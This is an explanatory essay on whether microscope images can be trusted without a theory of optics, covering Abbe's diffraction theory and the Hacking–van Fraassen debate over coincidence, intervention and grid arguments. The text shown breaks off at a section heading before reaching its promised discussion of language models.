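# Trusting microscope images without a theory of optics, and whether the argument carries over to language models

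## How microscopes make images, and what is in dispute

A light microscope uses lenses to form an enlarged image of something too small to see with the naked eye. Naturalists have used them since the seventeenth century, and some of what they found is still accepted. In 1628 William Harvey, who worked out the circulation of the blood, could only suppose that fine vessels joined the arteries to the veins. *How to Study Life*, a historian's chapter on the French anatomist Xavier Bichat, recounts that Marcello Malpighi saw these vessels through a microscope around 1660. Malpighi had no correct account of how the microscope made its image, and nobody did until 1873, when Ernst Abbe, a physicist at Jena, published the theory that physics students still learn.

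For two centuries, people relied on microscopes they misunderstood, and a fair number of the beliefs they formed were true. The best-known account of what entitled them to those beliefs is *Microscopes*, a chapter of the philosopher Ian Hacking's *Representing and Intervening* (1983). Hacking held that people "rightly believed much of what they saw" before Abbe, although their theory was crude and, as it turned out, wrong. If so, a grasp of optics cannot have been what justified them. Hacking was arguing partly against Bas van Fraassen, whose *The Scientific Image* (1980) left people free to withhold belief from anything that only a microscope can show, however good the optics. Some optics has to come first, because the dispute is partly about how microscopes can mislead.

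### Blurred lenses and Bichat's ban

An artifact is a feature of an image that comes from the instrument or the preparation of the specimen rather than the specimen itself. Early microscopes produced many. Hacking counts about eight aberrations, or systematic faults of focus, in a bare light microscope, and singles out two.

Polishing glass by random rubbing gives it a spherical surface, which does not bring all rays to one point. This defect is called spherical aberration. Rays that arrive at a small angle i nearly meet at one point, because sin i and i (in radians) are then almost equal. They differ by about a tenth of one per cent at 5 degrees and by 4 to 5 per cent at 30 degrees. Steep rays therefore focus at a different place from shallow ones, which blurs the image of each point on the specimen. Strong microscope lenses need steep rays, so their spherical aberration is severe.

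Chromatic aberration arises because glass bends blue light more than red. The two colours focus at different distances, so the observer sees a sharp red image on top of a blue smear, or the reverse. A pair of lenses made from different kinds of glass can cancel the difference for one red and one blue wavelength. Newton had written that such a correction was physically impossible, which discouraged people from trying. Opticians had the idea by 1758, but it was slow to reach microscopes. According to *How to Study Life*, both aberrations seriously hampered observers until about the 1830s. Microscopists saw globules in living material that were not really there, and Hacking reports that the globules' existence was still seriously debated in the 1860s.

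In 1800, Bichat, whom many regard as the founder of histology, the study of tissues, would not allow a microscope in his laboratory. "When people observe in conditions of obscurity each sees in his own way," he wrote, in the translation Hacking gives. He sorted the solid parts of the body into twenty-one tissues by dissecting, soaking and boiling them and watching how they reacted to chemicals.

Blur was only part of the reason for the ban. *How to Study Life* also traces it to a doctrine Bichat shared with other Paris physicians, which held that legitimate knowledge comes from the unaided senses and that a device that artificially sharpens them distorts their role. On this view, looking for structures the senses could not detect meant looking for first causes, which no one could discover. Bichat did use a hand lens, without apology. The chapter treats this as fairly consistent with the doctrine,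 since a hand lens magnifies only a little, seems to distort nothing and needs no prepared specimen. His many pages on "exhalant" vessels, which nobody could see at all, were less consistent with it.

Better lenses removed one of the two reasons for the ban, the complaint about blur. Hacking calls the ban perfectly sensible for 1800 but thinks the case for it has gone. No improvement in lenses could remove the other reason, which is that the unaided senses have a special standing on principle. Van Fraassen is far friendlier to instruments than Bichat was, but he also gives the unaided senses such a standing, so the quality of modern microscopes does not by itself settle the argument.

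### Abbe's account of the image

Abbe came to the theory through a manufacturing problem. In *Beiträge zur Theorie des Mikroskops und der mikroskopischen Wahrnehmung* (1873), Abbe observed that makers had built microscopes almost entirely by skilled trial and error, whereas Joseph von Fraunhofer had long since based telescope design on calculation. Abbe and the instrument maker Carl Zeiss set out to calculate every curvature, thickness and opening in advance, and after years of work they succeeded. In the process, Abbe found that the image of the finest details depends on diffraction, the spreading of a wave as it passes an edge or a narrow gap, which begins in the object itself. Opticians had overlooked this, assuming that a microscope forms its image as a telescope or a camera does, by bending the rays from each point of the object to a matching point of the image.

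The simplest object for explaining how a microscope forms an image is a grating, a row of evenly spaced slits. Abbe began with the fine parallel lines on the shells of diatoms (microscopic algae) and soon moved to artificial gratings. The University of Oxford's *Resolution of the microscope*, a script for a student laboratory, describes image formation in stages, with a laser shining straight at the grating.

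Light leaves the grating in several separate beams. One, called the zeroth order, goes straight on. The others leave at angles θ that satisfy d sin θ = mλ, where d is the spacing of the slits, λ is the wavelength, and m is 1 for the first-order beam, 2 for the second, and so on. Finer spacing gives wider angles. The lens collects these beams and brings each to a bright spot in a plane behind it. The light then spreads out from the spots, and the waves overlap to form the image.

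Students can test this by covering some of the spots. If only the zeroth order gets through, they see a patch of light and no grating. If one first-order beam gets through as well, they see stripes at the correct spacing but with soft edges, which sharpen only as higher orders are let in. If they block the first order and let the zeroth and second through, the stripes appear at half the true spacing, so the image has twice as many lines as the object even though nothing is wrong with the lens. Abbe pointed out in 1873 that microscopists had assumed a faultless image always shows the object as it really is, and that this assumption fails for a whole class of observations.

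To resolve a spacing, that is, to show its lines as separate, a lens must collect at least one first-order beam along with the direct light. Finer detail throws that beam out at a wider angle, until it misses the lens altogether. The resulting limit is

d = λ/(2NA)

Here d is the smallest spacing the lens can resolve and λ is the wavelength of the light. NA is the numerical aperture, equal to n sin θ, where n is the refractive index of the material between the specimen and the lens (1 for air, about 1.5 for immersion oils) and θ is now half the angle of the widest cone of light the lens can take in. The factor of 2 comes from the angle of the lighting. When light arrives straight on, the direct beam passes through the middle of the lens, so the first-order beam can be at most half the lens's width away from it, which gives a limit of λ/NA. If the operator tilts the light so that the direct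 beam enters at one edge, the first-order beam can enter at the opposite edge, and the lens can resolve a spacing half as large.

For green light with a wavelength of 500 nanometres (billionths of a metre) and an NA of 1.4, the limit is 500/2.8, or about 180 nanometres. A dry lens can reach only 250 nanometres at best, because NA cannot exceed 1 in air. A light microscope can therefore show a bacterium 1,000 nanometres long, but not the structure of a 100-nanometre virus. More magnification does not help. In *The Relation of Aperture and Power in the Microscope* (1882), Abbe wrote of "empty amplification" and reckoned that magnifying beyond 1,000 to 1,200 times reveals no further detail with a lens of aperture 1.0.

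The 1882 paper also helps explain Malpighi's success. Abbe wrote that even lenses of modest aperture show structures many wavelengths across faithfully, while the widest lenses then in existence show structures only a few wavelengths across incompletely or in altered form. A capillary is ten or more wavelengths wide, and for objects of that size the old picture of rays travelling from point to point was accurate enough for Malpighi to get the right answer. This does not show that the old picture was what justified his belief, since nobody before 1873 could have known at what size it became unreliable.

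Some microscopists thought Abbe had shown that they did not really see through their instruments. A president of the Royal Microscopical Society declared microscopic vision to be of its own kind: "There is and there can be no comparison between microscopic and macroscopic vision." Simon Gage's *The Microscope*, for decades the standard American textbook, included the passage in many editions. Gage was not wholly persuaded, and in the 1901 edition he noted that many still favoured the older view that a microscope works like the eye or a camera. By 1916 he conceded that some striking experiments supported Abbe, but objected that nobody uses a microscope under those experimental conditions. Hacking found much the same wording still there in 1941.

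The president's declaration goes too far. As the University of Oxford script points out, diffraction limits every imaging system, including telescopes and the human eye. Treating light as straight rays is an approximation that works when the details are large compared with the wavelength. Microscopists work near the diffraction limit more often than other observers do.

The older craft continued after the correct theory appeared. According to Hacking, the best English microscopes still resolved as well as those from Zeiss or better as late as 1910. Their makers worked from experience, though they had also copied a few ideas from Abbe, so they didn't work entirely without theory. Hacking credits the surge of discoveries after 1860 more directly to aniline dyes than to Abbe. Most living matter is transparent, and the dyes made it visible, but they usually killed the cell and often damaged it,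 which introduced new kinds of artifacts. Theory later led to new kinds of instrument. According to MacTutor, an online archive of mathematical biography, Frits Zernike used Abbe's findings to derive phase contrast, a method that shows transparent cells without dye. This history is about how people build good microscopes, and someone who can build one may still wonder what to believe when looking through it.

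### Realism, constructive empiricism and the observable

Van Fraassen starts by asking how much of a theory scientists believe when they accept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* describes two answers. The first is scientific realism, which holds that science aims at a literally true story of what the world is like, and that to accept a theory is to believe it is true. A realist who accepts the textbook account of blood believes that blood contains platelets, cell fragments two or three thousandths of a millimetre across that help it clot.

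Van Fraassen's alternative is constructive empiricism, the view that science aims at empirically adequate theories and that accepting a theory involves believing only that it is empirically adequate. A theory is empirically adequate if it is right about everything observable, including future events and past events that nobody witnessed, whether or not it is right about anything else. Something is observable if humans can perceive it without instruments under suitable conditions. Van Fraassen offers this as a rough guide and accepts that "observable" has borderline cases, since his view needs only clear cases on either side. What humans can observe depends on their bodies and surroundings, so it is a question for science.

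A constructive empiricist can accept the theory of platelets, use it to treat patients and expect it to predict correctly how long a cut will bleed. She can also expect it to predict the pattern in the eyepiece or on the photograph, because people can see a photograph with the naked eye. She may still leave open whether anything in the blood corresponds to that pattern. This differs from the older positivism of Gustav Bergmann, who wrote in 1943 that microscopic objects are physical things only by courtesy of language. Van Fraassen takes "there are platelets in the blood" literally, as a statement that is either true or false.

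The argument now depends on the distinction between the observable and the merely theoretical, which Grover Maxwell had attacked in 1962. Maxwell described a series that runs from looking through a window pane to looking through spectacles, binoculars, a low-power microscope and a high-power microscope. Each step is small, and seeing does not obviously give way to inferring at any of them. New technology also keeps making visible what earlier people could not see. Maxwell concluded that the distinction has no bearing on what exists.

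Van Fraassen grants the vagueness but denies that there is a continuum. Someone looking through a window can open it and see the same thing unaided, and someone using binoculars can often walk close enough to do without them. The moons of Jupiter, seen through a telescope, also count as observable because a traveller who went there could see them with the naked eye. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this depends on facts about the moons and about human beings, not on whether anyone ever makes the trip. But a person could not see a blood platelet unaided from anywhere. On Hacking's reading, van Fraassen's break in the series therefore comes between the magnifying glass and even a weak microscope.

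Van Fraassen draws the line between observable and unobservable by what human eyes can see unaided, not by Abbe's limit, the smallest spacing a good light microscope can resolve. A platelet is more than ten times wider than that limit, so the microscope resolves its outline easily, but the platelet is still unobservable in his sense. His position therefore doesn't depend on the claim that diffraction makes microscopic vision unlike ordinary vision.

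### Justified, required, or seen

"Should we trust the microscope?" can stand for several questions, and much of the disagreement comes from people answering one as if it were another.

The question may be about the believer, for example whether Malpighi was justified in believing in capillaries. Hacking's three arguments (from interfering with specimens, from the agreement of unrelated instruments, and from a grid of known design) bear most directly on this question. The dispute over optics does too, because practical skill alone might justify a person's belief, or the person might also need some theory of the instrument, even a borrowed or half-understood one.

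The question may instead be about the person who declines to believe. Suppose a colleague of Malpighi's looks at the same specimen and uses the supposed capillaries in every calculation, but stays agnostic about whether they exist. Van Fraassen thinks the colleague is not being irrational. He also thinks Malpighi's belief may be rational, because on his permissive view of rationality people may believe more than their evidence requires as long as they remain coherent. He calls the believer a scientific gnostic and the abstainer a scientific agnostic, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that a constructive empiricist can be either. A proof that Malpighi was justified would therefore not refute van Fraassen. His opponents have to show that the agnostic is making a mistake, which is much harder, and Hacking does try to show this in places.

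The dispute may also be about whether looking into a microscope is really seeing. Hacking uses the word "see" broadly, but warns that little follows from it. A reader could move van Fraassen's line between the observable and the unobservable to include whatever a light microscope shows, and keep the rest of his philosophy. Physicists talk of having "seen" neutrinos, and Hacking remarks that this shows they are realists but doesn't show that neutrinos exist. People can also have excellent reason to believe in something they don't see, as a sonar operator may with a submarine.

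## Hacking's case for trusting the image without optics

Hacking first made his case in the 1981 paper "Do We See through a Microscope?" The paper is included in *Images of Science*, a 1985 collection in which several philosophers address van Fraassen directly. In *Experimental Questions*, Franklin (1993) looked back on the paper's title question as a starting point. The chapter *Microscopes* discusses the same material at length.

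Hacking defends a fairly modest claim. He follows E. M. Slayter, who wrote an optics textbook for biologists, in describing the microscope image as a map of the interactions between the specimen and whatever radiation forms the image. Hacking calls the map good if, once the viewer has set artifacts aside, the parts of the image stand in the same spatial relations as parts of the specimen. Trusting an image in this sense means believing that the specimen has some structure laid out in that way. The viewer need not believe anything about what the structure is made of or what it does.

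### Building an instrument and using one

"One needs theory to make a microscope," Hacking writes, but not to use one. The phase contrast microscope, for example, would have been hard to invent without the wave theory of light. But he thinks philosophers overrate the role of theory even in building microscopes. Engineers went ahead with the electron microscope although theory suggested that the beam would burn the specimen almost at once. The acoustic microscope, which forms images with very high-frequency sound, was an obvious idea for decades before electronics became fast enough to build one.

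Hacking's example of using a microscope without theory is the interference-contrast microscope. It makes visible the differences in how strongly parts of a specimen bend light, and also puts lopsided fringes around objects. Optics explains the fringes, but Hacking says users can learn to disregard them "quite empirically". Someone who finds the same lopsided edge on every air bubble and speck of dust has good reason, even without knowing wave theory, to leave it out of a drawing of a cell. Hacking adds that hardly any biologists know enough optics to satisfy a physicist, and that some first-class technicians don't know much biology either.

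Hacking also points out that any physics involved is the physics of light, which has nothing to do with the cells or crystals on the slide. A biologist can therefore rely on it without reasoning in a circle, as they would if they used a theory of the cell to decide which images of cells to believe.

Hacking thinks that overturning the optics doesn't shake people's confidence in microscope images, which suggests that the confidence doesn't come from optics. The microscopists before Abbe are one example, and Heinz Post, a philosopher of physics, gave him another in a letter. Post's example involves the field emission microscope, which has no lenses. A strong electric field pulls electrons out of the point of a very sharp metal needle in a vacuum. The electrons spread out on their way to a screen, which shows an enormously enlarged map of where on the point they came out. Molecules sitting on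 the point change the map.

Post had used pictures of anthracene, a molecule made of three joined benzene rings. People thought such pictures confirmed August Kekulé's 1865 proposal that benzene is a ring of six carbon atoms. The original theory was that the pictures were essentially shadows of the molecules. Much later, Post learned that physicists had dropped this theory and now attributed the patterns to diffraction, but people continued to believe the pictures.

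This suggests that their confidence didn't depend on the explanation. It is less clear whether that confidence was justified, and the rest of the instrument's history is awkward for Hacking. In 1950, Erwin Müller published field emission pictures of phthalocyanine, a blue-green dye. X-ray diffraction had already shown in 1934 that the molecule is shaped like a four-leaf clover, and some of Müller's patterns had four leaves. According to Yamaguchi (2013), in *The direct observations of phthalocyanines*, other researchers were sceptical of Müller's reading because of experimental and theoretical results.

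Yanagisawa, Bohn and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Field emission microscope for a single fullerene molecule* that physicists had gone seventy years without settling what the patterns molecules produce in a field emission microscope meant, or even whether each pattern came from one molecule or a cluster. The 2022 experiments used fullerenes, hollow balls of sixty carbon atoms, and these also produced peculiar patterns such as two leaves. Other molecules give patterns that look the same, so a clover on the screen is poor evidence of a clover-shaped molecule.

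Yanagisawa and colleagues concluded from the experiments and from simulations that each pattern comes from a single molecule on top of a layer of others. Electrons leaving the metal pass through that molecule, so the pattern should reflect its orbitals, the regions its electrons can occupy. This explanation differs from both of those in Post's story.

Yanagisawa, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Photon-energy-programmable subnanometric electron birth-site control*, then got two different pictures of a single fullerene molecule by lighting it with laser pulses of either 2.99 or 3.18 electronvolts, both at the violet end of the spectrum. One energy produced an oval ring on the screen and the other produced two separate lobes. The pattern switched back and forth as they alternated the energies, which rules out lasting damage to the molecule as the cause. Changing the power or polarisation of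 the light did not change the pattern's shape. The simulations reproduced both patterns by having electrons leave through different groups of orbitals, so reading the molecule's shape directly from either picture would give the wrong answer.

Benzene is a ring, so the people in Post's story held a true belief. But it is doubtful that the pictures showed rings, because their estimated resolution is about 0.3 nanometres even for an isolated molecule, roughly the width of one benzene ring. Post's example is good evidence that belief in an image can persist after the theory of the instrument is given up, but weak evidence that such belief is reasonable, since a mistaken belief could persist in the same way. Hacking himself asks whether the whole business is "a sort of confidence trick". He answers that microscopists have other ways to separate artifacts from real structure, and his case depends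 on how good those are.

### Putting a needle into the cell

Biologists do much more with a microscope than look through it, though Hacking thinks philosophers picture it as a box with a light at one end and a hole to peer through at the other. Beginners can't tell a speck of dust from a fruit fly's salivary gland, and Hacking says they won't learn to until they start dissecting a fruit fly under the microscope. He compares this to George Berkeley's theory that people see in three dimensions only because they have learned to connect what they see with touch and movement. Scuba divers likewise learn to see under water by swimming around.

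Hacking's main example is microinjection. A biologist makes a fine glass needle under the microscope and brings it up to a cell. Through the microscope, she sees the needle jerk through the cell wall. She then gently turns a screw on a plunger, which is large enough to see with the naked eye and hold in the hand, and watches fluid ooze from the needle's tip into the part of the cell she chose. Hacking also imagines bursting the cell by mistake and having to start again with another.

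This is intervention, a deliberate change to one thing made to see what else changes. It is better than looking because the biologist knows what happens at one end of the process without the microscope. She feels the screw turn and can see the plunger move. If the supposed cell wall were a ring produced by the lens, it would be very odd for it to dent when the needle reached it and leak when she turned the screw too far. Such a ring should stay put, or move when she changes the focus or the lighting. The test also requires almost no knowledge of optics, since she only has to know which way to turn the screw and what a punctured bag of fluid does.

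She still watches the result through the microscope, so the test isn't fully independent of the image. Hacking says only that injecting a particular part of a cell reinforces the conviction that the part is there as imaged. Elsewhere in the book he draws a much larger conclusion from the manipulation of things nobody can see, but his point about microinjection doesn't depend on it.

### The dots in the platelets

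Hacking's most fully developed argument came out of his first experience in a laboratory. Under a low-powered electron microscope, blood platelets contain small dark dots. Biologists called them dense bodies, meaning only that they are dense to electrons and so show up without staining when an electron beam passes through the platelet. The dots moved and varied in density with the stage of the cell's development and with disease, so researchers guessed that they might be important in the biology of blood. But they might also have been artifacts of the electron microscope.

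The obvious test was to look for the same dots by a different physical means. This was feasible because an electron microscope at low power resolves about as much as a good light microscope. Not every technique showed the dots, but fluorescence microscopy did. The microscopist treats the specimen with a dye that absorbs light at one wavelength and emits it at another, and the instrument blocks the original light so that only the dye's glow forms the image.

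The hard part was making sure that both instruments imaged the same spot. The researchers fixed slices of platelets onto a tiny metal grid with a capital letter marking each square. They took electron micrographs and picked out places where the dots made a striking arrangement. Then they prepared those specimens for fluorescence and photographed them again. If the first picture came from square P, they could find square P in the second and compare the two. The grid, the general structure of the cell and the dots all had the same arrangement in both.

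Richard Skaer, the biologist who mentored Hacking in the laboratory, had expected to prove that the dots were artifacts. Five minutes after he began examining the finished micrographs, he knew he had been wrong.

Hacking calls the reasoning behind this the argument from coincidence. Passing electrons through a slice and collecting the glow of a dye are physical processes with virtually nothing in common. Each might produce spurious dots, but for both to produce them repeatedly in the same places would be "a preposterous coincidence". He notes that nobody in a laboratory recites this argument. People put the pictures side by side and see that the dots match. The argument is a philosopher's account of why it is reasonable for them to be convinced so quickly.

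Hacking gives no figures, but a rough calculation shows how strong the argument can be. A dense body is about a tenth as wide as a platelet, so around 80 fit side by side within a platelet's outline. Suppose one picture shows five dots. There are about 24 million ways to choose 5 places out of 80, so if the second instrument scattered five spurious dots at random, the chance of it hitting the same five places would be about 1 in 24 million. If the dots are really in the platelet, we should expect a match. A thin slice will contain fewer dots, but several matching slices make up for that. The calculation rules out luck but not a fault common to both methods, and the likelihood of such a fault depends on how independent the methods were.

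Agreement between two unrelated processes is stronger evidence when the match is detailed. In Müller's case, X-ray diffraction and field emission seemed to agree because both gave a simple four-leaf pattern for phthalocyanine, but the field emission microscope produces similar patterns for molecules of other shapes. A match in the irregular positions of several dots, in one marked square of one specimen, is much less likely to happen by accident.

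Later work supports Skaer's pictures. Biologists now call dense bodies dense granules. *Hermansky-Pudlak Syndrome*, a 2025 review of an inherited disorder in which platelets lack them, reports three to eight per platelet, each 200 to 300 nanometres in diameter, just above the resolution limit of a good light microscope. They store calcium, serotonin and the small molecules ADP and ATP. When a platelet releases its granules, the ADP and serotonin help activate other platelets, and people without working granules have impaired clotting. *Beyond Hemostasis*, a 2026 review, reports that the contents also act on immune cells.

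The granules are also visible with much less preparation than Skaer's slices had. *Postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome in post-COVID-19 long-hauler patients* (2025) includes an electron micrograph of a whole platelet, washed and air-dried without fixative. The granules stand out because their calcium is opaque to electrons. This makes it hard to argue that slicing or fixing the platelets creates the dots.

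### Why this is not the usual argument for realism

Many philosophers have defended scientific realism with a similar-sounding argument. They say that a theory that correctly predicts a wide range of phenomena is probably true, since it would be a cosmic accident for a false theory to get so much right. This is a form of inference to the best explanation, which Hacking criticises earlier in the same book. So he has to explain why his own appeal to coincidence is different, and he gives four reasons.

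Hacking says that comparing microscope images may not involve a theoretical vocabulary, meaning one for the hidden things a theory postulates. The usual argument tries to reach that vocabulary from the one for what people observe. When Skaer compared his pictures, he used "dense body" to mean something that shows up in the electron microscope without staining, and the term implied no theory of what the thing was.

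Hacking also denies that he is explaining anything. In his view, saying that some kind of thing of unknown nature is responsible for the dots does not explain their arrangement. He has no theory that predicts a wide range of phenomena, so he cannot be inferring a theory's truth from its success.

Hacking thinks the most important difference may be the question being asked. Realists and their opponents argue over whether something like the electron is a real thing that nobody can observe or only a tool of thought. Skaer wanted to know whether the dots were structures in the platelet or products of the instrument. Everyone agreed that there were dots on the micrograph, and the experiment could have supported either answer.

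Hacking's denial that he is explaining anything is the least convincing of the four. "The pictures match because the platelet has bodies in those places" sounds like an explanation, if a thin one. But he doesn't need the denial, because the calculation about the 80 places only compares how likely a match is if the dots are real with how likely it is if they are not. That comparison doesn't require deciding what counts as the best explanation.

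His point that the question is different is much stronger, because it keeps the argument local. A person can accept that Skaer showed the dots are real structure and still doubt that successful theories in general are true. But a local argument may not answer van Fraassen, who, according to Larraín's (2024) summary, would let us claim only that we see images through a microscope.

### A grid drawn large and shrunk

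Hacking aims his argument of the grid at van Fraassen. Van Fraassen's traveller could fly to Jupiter to look at its moons, but nobody can shrink to the size of a paramecium. Hacking replies that people routinely shrink the thing they want to look at, as with the lettered grids in the platelet experiment.

To make a gridded disc, someone draws a very large grid in pen and ink and letters the corner of each square. The drawing is reduced photographically, and metal is deposited on the result using standard techniques. The finished discs are barely visible to the naked eye, and suppliers sell them in tubes of up to 1,000. Through almost any kind of microscope, a viewer sees the same shapes and letters that the person drew.

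Hacking cannot seriously doubt that the disc in his tweezers has the structure of a labelled grid. People made it that way, by a process as reliable as other high-quality mass production, and a dozen kinds of microscope that work on unrelated principles all show the grid. If the disc were not a grid, the process that shrank the original drawing would have to have gone wrong, and all twelve kinds of microscope would have to make the result look like the drawing anyway. Hacking says that anyone who still doubted the grid would have to believe in a Cartesian demon of the microscope, a version of the all-powerful deceiver that Descartes imagined.

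Hacking says here that withholding belief in the grid would be absurd, not just that belief is reasonable. An opponent of van Fraassen has to show this stronger claim.

Using more instruments strengthens the case only if they rely on different physical processes. Hacking thinks that different kinds of light microscope use largely unrelated properties of light. A polarising microscope has two filters set at right angles, which together block all the light unless something in the specimen rotates its polarisation, as muscle fibres do. A phase contrast microscope makes transparent parts visible by delaying either the light that comes straight through the specimen or the light the specimen diffracts, relative to the other. Fluorescence microscopy depends on light being absorbed and given off again. The acoustic microscope uses sound instead of light, and responds to properties such as density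 and stiffness. If a faulty polarising filter distorted one image, that would be no reason to expect the same distortion in an image made with sound.

The argument looks circular. Hacking says he knows the microscope is accurate because of how people made the grid, and then says he knows the manufacturing is reliable because he can check it with the microscope. The circle isn't obviously vicious, because two witnesses who have never met can support each other's stories even if nobody has vouched for either beforehand. The shrinking process is in effect another independent source of evidence, and it starts with a drawing that anyone can see. But this makes the grid a case of the argument from coincidence with an extra process added, and if that argument has no force against van Fraassen, it is unclear how much the grid adds.

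The grid also tests a microscope only on a high-contrast metal pattern, far coarser than a dense body, so Abbe's warning about fine structures applies here. Someone who has read the grid's letters correctly has good reason to trust the microscope with other high-contrast structures of about that size. For a faint structure a hundred times smaller, they would need further evidence, such as Skaer's matching pictures.

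### What Hacking concedes

Hacking doesn't think agreement between instruments is conclusive. He compares it to seeing dark patches on a road on a hot day. If they stay in the same place when you look from several angles, you conclude that they are puddles and not a mirage, but you may still be wrong. He says people make mistakes with microscopes in much the same way as with their eyes.

He also says images are only a small part of what convinces biologists. In 1947, *Life* magazine printed an electron micrograph on its cover as the first photograph of the gene. The molecular biologist Gunther Stent later said the title made no sense, because nobody at the time understood well enough what a gene was. Biologists became convinced that the bands on chromosomes are real partly by seeing them and partly by working out what they do.

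Biochemistry also contributes, by showing that the structures in the image have distinct chemical properties. Hacking even calls biological microscopy blind without biochemistry. For example, Skaer's pictures showed that the dense bodies were there, but it took chemistry to find out that they store calcium and serotonin.

Hacking concedes more to optics than his slogan about using and making suggests. In discussing the grid, he says that designers know in principle exactly how an instrument will work, because optics is so well understood. At the end of *Microscopes*, he lists a clear understanding of most of the physics among the sources of a microscopist's conviction, though he says it plays a relatively small part. The argument from coincidence still requires the user to know one very easy piece of physics, that the two instruments work in unrelated ways. Skaer had to know that electrons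 were forming one picture and glowing dye the other, but he didn't need Abbe's theory for that.

Hacking's argument doesn't depend on the word "seeing", as his remark about neutrinos showed. In *Experience generalized*, the philosopher John Norton argues that human sight was the wrong standard to choose because it is so prone to illusions.

The evidence Hacking describes is much better for a biologist in 1983 than for Malpighi in 1660. Malpighi had no electron microscope or fluorescent dye to check his capillaries with, and no lettered grids, so the argument from coincidence can't have entitled him to believe in them. Of Hacking's three arguments, he could use only interference, along with whatever skill he had gained from practice. That may have been enough for capillaries, but it was not enough for the fine texture of tissue, where the spurious globules continued to mislead people. This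 is probably how Hacking can defend both the early microscopists and Bichat's ban.

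## Van Fraassen's case for withholding belief

Van Fraassen answered Hacking in 1985, in "Empiricism in the Philosophy of Science", a long essay in *Images of Science* that spends only about two pages on microscopes. He replied to the argument from coincidence and the argument of the grid. Kusch (2015), in *Microscopes and the Theory-Ladenness of Experience in Bas van Fraassen's Recent Work*, sets out and defends these replies, and points out that van Fraassen did not answer the argument from interference, the one about the needle in the cell.

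In his replies, van Fraassen only has to show that a person may look at the matching pictures and leave open whether the dots in Skaer's platelets are artifacts.

### Why two instruments might agree

Suppose a laboratory buys a second microscope and adjusts it until its pictures of a familiar specimen look like the pictures from the first. The pictures of that specimen then match because the laboratory made them match. Van Fraassen suggested that something like this may explain the coincidence that impressed Hacking. If people use one microscope as the standard for correcting the other, the two do not provide independent evidence.

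This can happen, but it fits the platelets badly. Adjusting the focus, contrast or magnification changes the whole picture at once. It can't put five dots in the right places on a specimen that nobody has yet examined with the second instrument, and Skaer expected the pictures to disagree. A subtler version of the worry is that microscopists create part of the agreement by selecting techniques. Some techniques did not show the dots, and microscopists might keep those that agree with the electron microscope and decide that the others must be missing something. That could explain why they ended up with a second technique that shows dots, but not why the dots lie in the same places.

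Van Fraassen also argued that genuine agreement between instruments needn't mean a faithful picture. Two instruments that work in similar ways will produce similar pictures of the same thing. This explains the match whether or not either picture has the same layout as the thing. Abbe's experiments with gratings provide an example. If two microscopes block the first-order beams and let the second-order beams through, both will show the lines half as far apart as they really are.

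How much this helps depends on how similar the instruments are. Hacking chose electrons and fluorescent dye because they have so little in common. The reply covers that case only if the platelet contains something that isn't arranged like the dots, but that electrons and dye each turn into dots in the same arrangement. Van Fraassen proposed no candidate, and he would say he doesn't need one, because he isn't asserting that any such thing exists.

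### Shrinking a grid in ten steps

Van Fraassen objected that Hacking's grid argument is circular. Hacking trusts the microscope because it shows the same pattern that was shrunk to make the grid, but part of his reason for believing the shrinking preserved the pattern is that the microscope shows it.

People can check some of the shrinking without a microscope, which weakens the objection. Suppose someone draws a grid with letters 64 millimetres high, photographs it at half size, then photographs each result at half size until she has done ten steps. The letters come out 32 millimetres high, then 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 and 0.5. A person with normal sight can read letters down to about 0.36 millimetres high at a distance of 25 centimetres, so she can check the first seven steps by eye. After the eighth step the letters are 0.25 millimetres high, too small for her to read, and after the tenth they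 are about 0.06 millimetres high.

For seven steps, she has compared what went in with what came out, and the letters have kept their shapes and positions. This gives her a reason that doesn't depend on a microscope to expect the same of the eighth step. If a microscope then shows the right letters, she has two pieces of evidence that support each other, and neither depends entirely on the other. Van Fraassen's objection is fair to Hacking's version of the argument, but someone who starts with the visible steps can avoid the circular reasoning.

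The constructive empiricist need only say that at the eighth step a person may leave it open whether the letters are still there. But the camera works the same way at that step as at the earlier ones. The only change is that most people can no longer read the result. A short-sighted person who can focus at 10 centimetres still could, so for her the checking would stop one step later.

He also can't say that people should believe only what someone has checked. Suppose a seventh-step disc burns before anyone looks at it. Its letters were observable, since anyone who looked could have read them, so a constructive empiricist who accepts the theory of the process believes that they were there. But he suspends belief about the letters on an eighth-step disc that lies on the table in front of him. The evidence for those letters is a little weaker, because nobody has checked letters of that size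 by eye, but it is the same kind of evidence, and the letters are only one halving smaller.

He can answer this consistently. The seven checks support a broad generalisation, that the process preserves letters of any size, and a narrower one, that it preserves letters people can read. Both fit everything she has seen, but he believes only the narrower one. Some caution about the broad one is sensible, because it is false. Diffraction limits the camera as it limits a microscope, so letters a thousandth of a millimetre high would blur, because their strokes are about as fine as light can resolve. But it would take sixteen halvings to make letters that small. The physics of the process therefore gives a reason to stop trusting it at about the sixteenth step. The reason for stopping at the eighth comes from human eyesight, which plays no part in the process.

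Van Fraassen also objected that the grid argument is an inference to the best explanation, whatever Hacking intended. Hacking prefers an accurate microscope to a Cartesian demon because it explains the picture better. A believer could try to avoid this objection, as with the dots, by asking only how likely the match would be if the structure were real and how likely if it were not. But the believer would still need an opinion to start with, because that comparison only determines how far to change it.

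Van Fraassen made this point about evidence in general in the same 1985 essay, which Norton quotes in the chapter *Constructive Empiricism* (2025). Van Fraassen describes a man in a glass booth who receives all his evidence on a ticker tape and adjusts his earlier opinions to fit. If the tape prints only statements about observable things, the man can have no significant opinions about unobservable things unless he already had some when he entered the booth.

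A person's new odds equal her old odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence. Suppose the evidence favours real structure by 24 million to one, the figure for five matching dots when the only rival explanation is random scatter. Someone who starts out a million to one against will end up 24 to one in favour, a probability of 96 per cent. To remain agnostic, she must decline to give the structure any minimum probability at the start, however small. If she treats every starting probability between 0 and 1 as open, then every final probability between 0 and 1 is open too. Van Fraassen can allow this, but it is a very thorough agnosticism, and he doesn't apply it to the burned disc.

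Kusch thinks the 1985 replies are correct but grants that most readers, Hacking included, were unmoved by them. Seager (1995), in *Ground Truth and Virtual Reality*, called the response "formally correct yet fundamentally unsatisfying" and tried to strengthen it. Seager compared a scientist who works within a theory she doesn't believe to someone who enters a virtual reality, where she can do things as well as talk about them. Van Fraassen later gave a positive account of what microscopes do if they don't show people small things, which the 1985 essay lacked.

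### Windows, engines and rainbows

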